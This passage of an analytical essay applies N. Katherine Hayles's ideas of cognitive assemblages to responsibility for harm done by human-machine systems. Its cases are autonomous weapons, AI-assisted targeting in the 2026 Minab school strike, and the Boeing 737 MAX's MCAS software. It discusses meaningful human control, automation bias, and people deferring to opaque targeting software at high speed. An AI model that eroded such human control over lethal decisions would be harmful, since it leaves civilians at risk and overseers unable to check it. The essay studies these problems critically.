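Ordinary weapons are a greater difficulty for Leveringhaus. The crew of a howitzer can't call back a shell, and they rarely see the people it kills, yet few people think artillery is wrong for that reason. He has moved some way towards this view, and now says that none of three well-known arguments, including his own, shows that autonomous weapons are morally repugnant, and that some of them fail to distinguish these weapons from older ones. He worries mainly that autonomous weapons are unpredictable, and he finds the accidental deaths they might cause more troubling than the intended ones.

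Supporters of autonomous weapons argue that they would follow the laws of war more strictly than soldiers do and so reduce suffering. Although a machine can't feel pity, it also can't act out of revenge. But Leveringhaus doubts that a machine could reliably tell a fighter from a civilian, a judgement that often depends on what someone is doing and why. He expects armed forces to be more interested in weapons that attack more easily recognized targets, such as tanks, missiles and submarines.

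### Control with a person present

Many governments and campaigners want "meaningful human control" over weapons, which roughly means that a person has enough information, understanding and time to make a real choice about an attack. The political theorist Elke Schwarz, in *Autonomous weapons systems, Artificial Intelligence and the problem of meaningful human control*, doubts that anyone can have such control in a system that relies heavily on AI. She uses Hayles's idea of the cognitive assemblage to argue against the common view that a weapon is simply a tool that does what its user wants.

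Schwarz's examples are systems in which a person still fires the weapon. Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017, uses machine learning to find and track possible targets in drone video. The US Army's ATLAS programme aims to let the crew of a ground vehicle find, identify and engage targets three times faster than they can by hand. It gives them a list of "objects of interest" to choose from. The crew can reject everything on the list, but the software has already selected what they will consider and presented each item as a possible target.

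Opacity makes it harder for them to reject an item for good reasons. A system that learns from examples may learn the wrong thing, and its users may not find out. Schwarz describes a program that seemed to distinguish wolves from dogs but was detecting snow behind the wolves, and another that seemed to recognize camouflaged tanks but had learned to tell cloudy days from sunny ones. Neither story is very strong evidence about weapons. In the first, the researchers chose photographs that would mislead the program, to see whether people would notice. The second has circulated among computer scientists for decades in several versions and may never have happened.

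Schwarz's comparison with a human commander is more convincing. An operator who receives a doubtful order usually knows something about the officer who gave it, including the officer's training and prejudices, and can judge whether to challenge the order. The operator rarely knows as much about the data behind a computer's recommendation. Frequent software updates also make it hard to learn from experience how a system tends to fail.

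Speed adds to the problem. Drawing on the computer scientist Noel Sharkey, Schwarz distinguishes deliberate reasoning from the quick, automatic kind that people use for routine tasks. Automatic reasoning turns fragments into a familiar story and ignores doubts and missing evidence, and people tend to rely on it when time is short. Studies of people working with computers have also found "automation bias", a tendency to trust a machine's answer without looking for evidence against it. A weapons operator may have a few seconds to respond, while a trader has no time at all, but that is still too little time to check where a recommendation came from.

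Schwarz allows that training and experience might correct some of this. She also cites a 2017 master's thesis from Delft University of Technology, which found that military personnel in particular tended to see autonomous weapons as having a mind. That is thin evidence for a general claim about soldiers. She relies mostly on research into automation outside war, which makes it plausible that operators will defer to targeting software but does not show how often they do.

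Hayles and Schwarz agree that machines should not carry the moral burden. Schwarz says it must fall entirely on people, since only they can forgive, feel pity or sacrifice themselves. But if she is right about control, people are losing the conditions they need to carry it. Hayles's phrase about asymmetric responsibility doesn't resolve this, because a person may have most of the responsibility for a strike and very little influence over it. Schwarz still thinks meaningful human control is useful as a legal concept, because it guarantees a minimum of human involvement. She has since become more pessimistic, writing in *On the new demise of ethics* (Schwarz, 2025) that as AI becomes part of the basic infrastructure of armed forces, ethics has "taken a leave of absence".

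### The strike on a school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, a strike hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran. It killed 123 children, according to IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026). Zhang (2026), in *Trump Shrugs Off Minab Strike That Killed Over 100 Children*, reports that President Trump dismissed the evidence of US responsibility as "AI", although the Pentagon's internal investigations had acknowledged US responsibility.

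US forces were using the Maven Smart System, Palantir's targeting and intelligence software. According to O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, the system helped US and Israeli forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 in the first month. The first figure averages one target every 86 seconds, although staff had presumably prepared many of the targets beforehand and worked on several at once.

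The public knows about the causes of the strike from press reports on a Pentagon review, which the department had not released when O'Connor wrote in late November. According to IBTimes UK, the review found that outdated intelligence, cuts to the staff who work on civilian harm, and reliance on Palantir's system contributed. Chennamkulath (2026), in *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike*, explains that the site had changed but nobody had adequately updated the military's record of it.

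Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault (Outlook India, September 2026, *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*). The system reportedly also ran Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, at the time of the strike. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision, but that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike (The Next Web, June 2026, *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used*).

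*Unthought* is nine years older than the Minab strike, so applying it to the strike extends Hayles's account and is not her own analysis. If the press reports are right, the first mistake was leaving an old record in a database, long before anyone approved an attack. Other people and programs then relied on that record. With fewer staff working on civilian harm, someone was less likely to compare it with a recent picture. An investigator who looked only at the officer who approved the strike, or only at the software, would miss most of this.

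This kind of mistake can happen without AI. In 1999 the United States bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and later explained that its databases still showed the embassy at an old address. Maven may have changed the pace. Former officials told O'Connor that the AI systems had largely worked as programmed, and that the people behind them may have been unable to keep up. One of them, Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, said leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory". Schwarz had predicted something close to this, but only the unreleased review could show how long anyone spent on the school.

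The staff cuts are a harder test for Hayles. Somebody decided to have fewer people working to prevent civilian deaths, and listing that decision beside the workings of a database can make it look like another technical detail. Her asymmetry of responsibility helps to prevent that. Even if the software contributed, the people who kept the records, cut the staff, set the pace or approved the strike would bear more responsibility than any program. They are no less responsible if Palantir's denial is correct.

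### Current rules

The laws of war apply to autonomous weapons, but no treaty deals specifically with them. States have discussed them since 2013 under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, and in a formal expert group since 2017. Schwarz describes these talks as slow, though the participants broadly agree that people should keep a meaningful or appropriate level of control. The group works by consensus, and its deadline for proposing the elements of an agreement was the convention's review conference in November 2026. US policy does not prohibit autonomous weapons. The 2023 version of the Defense Department's Directive 3000.09 requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and that senior officials review most new autonomous weapons before the armed forces develop and field them. It does not require a person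 to approve each attack.

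## Who is in charge: Hayles's ethics for human-machine systems

Amoore notes that Hayles does not consider herself an "ethicist", but *Unthought* makes several ethical claims. The broadest is that we should worry less about the individual as the seat of responsibility and free will, and more about "the consequences of the actions the assemblage as a whole performs" (p. 37). The fast traders' programs were working normally on 6 May 2010, but by this standard that does not excuse the market's behaviour.

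She also writes that ethics "cannot be plastered on as an afterthought" (p. 204). It has to be part of how a system operates, so anyone who wants to improve the system must learn in detail how its people and machines affect one another, then look for inflection points at which to influence it. One example is the delay that the Investors Exchange built into its cable. Hayles does not expect such influence to amount to control, and she thinks the early cyberneticians were wrong to believe that feedback mechanisms would let people control the future (p. 202).

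In an interview with the podcast The Good Robot, Hayles compares ethics added at the end to icing on a cake, and says it should be "baked in from the beginning". She advises humanities scholars to visit engineers in their laboratories while designs can still change. She approves of the information-systems scholar Sarah Spiekermann's rule that designers should start from the value they want to achieve rather than from an impressive new function.

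Designers can use these ideas to decide what to aim for. But nobody can reproach an assemblage, and the ideas don't settle who should be held responsible when a system does harm.

### Four questions

Hayles turned to that problem five years after *Unthought*, in *Ethics for cognitive assemblages* (Hayles, 2022), a handbook chapter subtitled "Who's in charge here?". She complains that "alarmingly few" ethical frameworks suit such systems, because most consider only individual humans. She also discusses responsibility when an algorithm is involved, the harms peculiar to cognitive assemblages, whether algorithms could evolve ethical norms, and whether computational agents might themselves deserve ethical consideration. Her interviews and latest book show how she approaches these questions.

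One harm Hayles describes to The Good Robot comes from machines being faster than people. An algorithm predicts what someone is about to do and steers them with suggestions that work too fast for them to notice. Another is the police use of face recognition to search driving-licence photographs. The licensing office, the software company and the police may each be doing their usual work, but the driver agreed to the photograph for a licence, not for indefinite use in police searches. Hayles wants laws against both practices, and in *Bacteria to AI* she again calls for regulation of AI to protect safety and human rights.

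The chapter's bibliography includes a 2014 experiment on ethical norms by the roboticists Alan Winfield, Christian Blum and Wenguo Liu. Their robot simulated the result of each possible move and used the simulations to stop a second robot, which stood in for a person, from rolling into a hole. When two of these stand-ins were in danger, it often switched between them until it was too late, and in 14 of 33 trials it saved neither. The researchers had written the rule about preventing harm themselves, so the robot was applying a norm rather than evolving one.

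Hayles told the podcast that she knew of no AI system that anyone had shown to be conscious, and that people readily project minds like their own onto anything that responds to them. Yet *Bacteria to AI* calls humans "guardians" who must look after the welfare of every cognizer, including technical ones (p. 219, quoted in Larsen's 2026 review of the book). This is hard to accept as it stands, because Hayles's definition of cognition includes very simple programs, and it isn't clear what the welfare of a thermostat would consist of. Most people think a dog deserves consideration because it can suffer, but Hayles agrees that computers feel nothing, so she would need some other reason to include them.

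### The Boeing 737 MAX

The chapter's bibliography also lists news reports about the Boeing 737 MAX, including one on its reliance on a single sensor and another on pilots who had angrily pressed Boeing for a fix. Two of these airliners crashed soon after take-off, near Jakarta in October 2018 and near Addis Ababa in March 2019, killing 346 people. Official investigations give a fuller account than these reports. Applying Hayles's terms to their findings extends her work, and the resulting judgements about Boeing are not hers.

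The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, which tended to push the nose up when it was already high. Boeing therefore added software called MCAS. When a sensor on the fuselage showed the aircraft meeting the air at too steep an angle, MCAS moved the horizontal tail to bring the nose down. The aircraft had two such sensors, but MCAS read only one on any flight. If that sensor was wrong, MCAS pushed down the nose of an aircraft that was flying normally, and it could start again five seconds after the pilots corrected it. The University of York's *Accidental autonomy* (2019) says MCAS was in effect autonomous, because it "took decisions about stall without involving the pilots", though Boeing may never have thought of it that way. In Hayles's sense, MCAS was a cognizer that misread a sign when its sensor was wrong.

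The human decisions behind this came years earlier. Boeing's engineers at first let MCAS move the tail by up to 0.6 degrees at a time, then raised the limit to 2.5 degrees so that MCAS would also work at low speeds. They rated an unwanted activation as "major", a category below "hazardous" and "catastrophic", because they assumed that pilots would quickly recognize and counteract it. Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee concluded in October 2019 that a more severe rating should have ruled out relying on one sensor.

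In September 2020 the majority staff of the US House transportation committee reported that some people at Boeing had reason to doubt the assumption about pilots. The usual allowance for a pilot's reaction was four seconds, but a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten in a simulator, a delay long enough to be catastrophic. In 2015 an engineer had asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor.

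Boeing was also determined to let pilots of older 737s fly the MAX without simulator training, and had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million off each aircraft if regulators required the training. In 2016 Boeing's chief technical pilot asked the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. The officials who agreed didn't know that the system had become more powerful.

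The pilots of Lion Air flight 610 had never heard of the software that kept pushing the aircraft's nose down. A repair shop in Florida had miscalibrated one of the aircraft's sensors, which read 21 degrees too high. The crew of the aircraft's previous flight had faced the same fault and had cut the power to the motor that moves the tail, but they left this out of their written report. On flight 610 the captain brought the nose back up more than 20 times before handing over to the first officer, who corrected it less, and the aircraft dived into the sea.

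After that crash, the FAA estimated that without a fix there could be as many as 15 more crashes over the life of the fleet. It let the MAX keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software, and told pilots how to cut the power. The pilots of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 did so, but by then they were flying too fast to move the tail by hand. They switched the power back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

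Regulators then grounded the MAX, for 20 months in the United States. In the version that returned, MCAS compares both sensors, acts only once each time they show too steep an angle, and can't move the tail further than the pilots can counteract by pulling back. These changes are good examples of inflection points and show what it means to make ethics part of a system's operation. They were also fairly ordinary engineering, which Boeing could have included from the start.

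| Who | Part in the events | What happened to them |
|---|---|---|
| Boeing | Designed MCAS and misled the FAA about it | Agreed in 2021 to pay $2.5 billion, mostly to airlines; prosecutors later revived a fraud charge, and a judge dismissed it at their request in November 2025 |
| Dennis Muilenburg, chief executive | Publicly defended the MAX's safety after the first crash | Lost his job in 2019; later paid $1 million to settle a securities case without admitting wrongdoing |
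| Mark Forkner, chief technical pilot | Asked the FAA to leave MCAS out of the manual | Stood trial for fraud; a jury acquitted him in 2022 |
| FAA officials | Approved the aircraft and kept it flying after the first crash | Faced no charges; Congress tightened the law on certification |
| The repair shop | Miscalibrated the Lion Air sensor | Lost its FAA certificate |
| The pilots | Could not overcome the nose-down commands | Died; investigators disagreed about how far their actions contributed |

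None of this requires a new ethics. *The Ethical Failures Behind the Boeing Disasters* (2019), a philosopher's post on the Blog of the APA a month after the second crash, tentatively argued that Boeing's engineers and managers had violated at least three ethical principles, starting with the engineering profession's own code. Hayles's approach is more useful for explaining why so many people let the design through. The safety rating relied on the pilots' reactions, the pilots relied on the manual, and the FAA relied on what Boeing told it when approving the manual. Someone who checked only one of these might have found nothing alarming.

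### Blame that vanishes or lands nearby

Critics of distributed agency worry that it gives everyone an excuse. In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that learning machines create a responsibility gap. We normally blame people only for what they could foresee and control, and the makers of a machine that keeps learning may be unable to foresee or control what it does. If Hayles is right that no member of an assemblage makes the whole decision, each person involved can truthfully say that others contributed to it.

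The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish worries instead that the nearest human operator will absorb the blame, protecting the technology and the company behind it. She calls this a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a collision to protect the driver. When one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, prosecutors charged the safety driver but not the company. The driver eventually pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation.

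Elish's idea fits the 737 MAX better than Matthias's does. MCAS followed fixed rules and did not learn, and investigators could trace its behaviour to particular decisions, so many people could have been held responsible. But at a congressional hearing in 2019, Representative Sam Graves suggested that pilots trained in the United States would have coped. House staff had found failings throughout Boeing and the FAA, yet the Justice Department's 2021 agreement with Boeing stated that senior management had not facilitated the misconduct, and the only person to stand trial was a technical pilot whose lawyers called him a scapegoat.

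Amoore's book *Cloud Ethics* (2020) is mainly about learning systems, which are harder to trace. According to Jeffery's (2021) review of the book, Amoore argues that no individual can be responsible for the effects of a machine-learning algorithm, because many engineers, datasets and earlier algorithms went into it. The source code cannot settle who is responsible either, because the system keeps changing with use. When a surgeon operates with a robot, Amoore refuses to treat either as the root of the decision and speaks instead of a "composite form of being" (p. 66). In the abstract of the lecture *On Intuition*, Amoore observes that courts, by contrast, keep looking for an identifiable human to call to account, such as a particular surgeon.

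Amoore is right that a search for one author will often fail, but people can still be responsible. Two movers who drop a piano may both be at fault, even if neither could have lifted it alone. And some choices about a learning system are still easy to assign. Jeffery's own example is the weighting of factors in a counter-terrorism program, which affects how many innocent people it flags and perhaps how many civilians die. Amoore wants such weights to become a political matter, which requires somebody to defend them in public.

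In *Creativity and Nonconscious Cognition* (Zournazi and Hayles, 2022), Hayles discusses Amoore's example of a demonstrator whose image enters a surveillance database that later helps the police arrest someone else. An algorithm that finds only correlations hides the causes of such an arrest and makes responsibility harder to attribute. Hayles takes Amoore to be saying that ethics can't stop at this difficulty, and that we must find some way of "determining and attributing responsibility".

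Tobias Matzner, who wrote for the journal issue that Amoore introduced, objects to treating the human and the algorithm as rivals. He thinks this relies on the liberal picture of a self-contained person, and he studies "human-algorithmic ensembles" instead. Amoore reports his view that the "stability of the world" is a precondition of designing an algorithm, though she thinks machine learning benefits from instability. MCAS supports Matzner's view. It could work only if the sensor was accurate and pilots reacted in a few seconds, and Boeing had vouched for both conditions. When an ensemble fails, it is therefore worth asking who promised that the conditions its design required would continue to hold.

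The Dutch philosopher Peter-Paul Verbeek, whose *Moralizing Technology* (2011) Hayles also cites, asks the most of designers. He argues that technologies shape what people perceive and which choices they face. Ultrasound, for instance, presents a fetus as a possible patient and its parents as people who must decide about its future. Designers thus build morality into things whether they mean to or not. Like Hayles, Verbeek spreads moral agency across people and things, but he still wants designers to anticipate these effects and take responsibility for them. Boeing's omission from the manual had this kind of effect, because it determined what the pilots could recognize as well as what the aircraft could do.

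### Accountable but not responsible

Hayles's best answer to the worry about excuses comes from the philosophers Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders, whose distinction between accountability and responsibility she explains on The Good Robot. In her example, a dog trained for illegal fights is accountable for biting people, because it did the biting, but it isn't responsible, because it behaves as its trainer taught it to. The right response is "censure", which for a dog might mean keeping it away from people until it is retrained, and for malware might mean isolating and deleting it. A drone that kills is likewise "accountable but not responsible". Responsibility belongs to the people who designed the system and set the limits within which it acted.

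This separates contributing to a result from being morally responsible for it, which the objection treats as the same thing. Many members of an assemblage can contribute to a result without being equally responsible for it, and some may have no moral responsibility at all. Grounding the 737 MAX censured the aircraft, in Floridi and Sanders's sense, but did not excuse Boeing.

The answer still puts too much responsibility on designers. The person who trained the dog may not be the one who let it off the lead. With a drone, the commanders who launch it and the officials who set the policy also matter. Hayles's earlier phrase about the asymmetry of responsibility in "whether actions are finally taken" is a useful correction here. The FAA, which didn't design MCAS, could have grounded the MAX after the first crash.

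There may also be hundreds of designers, each with a small and fairly innocent part. Hayles's reading list for the podcast includes Floridi's 2016 paper on this problem, *Faultless Responsibility*. He proposes that when many harmless-looking actions add up to a harm, everyone in the network should bear responsibility for it, whatever they intended, much as some laws make manufacturers pay for defective products without proof of negligence. That would give companies a reason to be careful and would compensate victims, but it wouldn't establish who had done wrong. Hayles calls the distinction only a start, and says she can't begin to untangle who is responsible when a self-driving car crashes.

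### Free will in the later work

Hayles has been more emphatic about the limits of human agency since *Bacteria to AI* appeared in 2025. In an interview with Damiani (2025), in *When We Became Posthuman*, she calls it "a disastrous mistake" to think that human agency is the only kind at work in cognitive assemblages. This is compatible with her answer about responsibility. Boeing arguably made a version of this mistake when it relied on the pilots to correct any problem and paid too little attention to what the software would do in the meantime.

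Her doubts about free will are more damaging. She tells Damiani that it is "not so clear that free will really operates" in an assemblage that includes AI. Three years earlier she had told Zournazi that it no longer makes sense to treat the individual as the relevant decision-making unit, because computers have already gathered, analysed and filtered the information that people decide on. If responsibility depends on free will, her argument excuses designers as well as operators, since engineers also work with simulations, software and other people's data. They can't carry the larger share of responsibility if they weren't free to do otherwise.

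Hayles still thinks people can act as individuals. She says in the same interview that when Anna Karenina throws herself under a train, she must be acting as an individual, since her death is a disaster for all the bacteria that live in her. In The Good Robot's *Symbiosis From Bacteria to AI with N. Katherine Hayles* (2025), she calls this capacity "self-evident", even though gut bacteria may influence what we decide. She wants to rework liberal humanism, the tradition that prizes reason and free will, and keep what is good in it. Her description of humans as guardians with a responsibility for others would also make little sense if nobody could fulfil that responsibility or fail to.

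These remarks are easier to reconcile if she doubts only that people decide independently of everything around them, not that they decide at all. Many philosophers hold that a person is responsible if she can understand the reasons for and against an action and change course because of them, however much her surroundings have influenced her. Hayles's answer needs such a theory, but she doesn't set one out. Under this theory, the engineer who asked about the single sensor in 2015 differs from MCAS because he could see a reason to worry and raise it with colleagues who could have changed the design, whereas MCAS could only act on the number it received. The same test separates the people involved. Nobody had told the Lion Air pilots that MCAS existed, so they had little chance to respond to the right reasons, while the FAA had reason to act because its own estimate was 15 more crashes.
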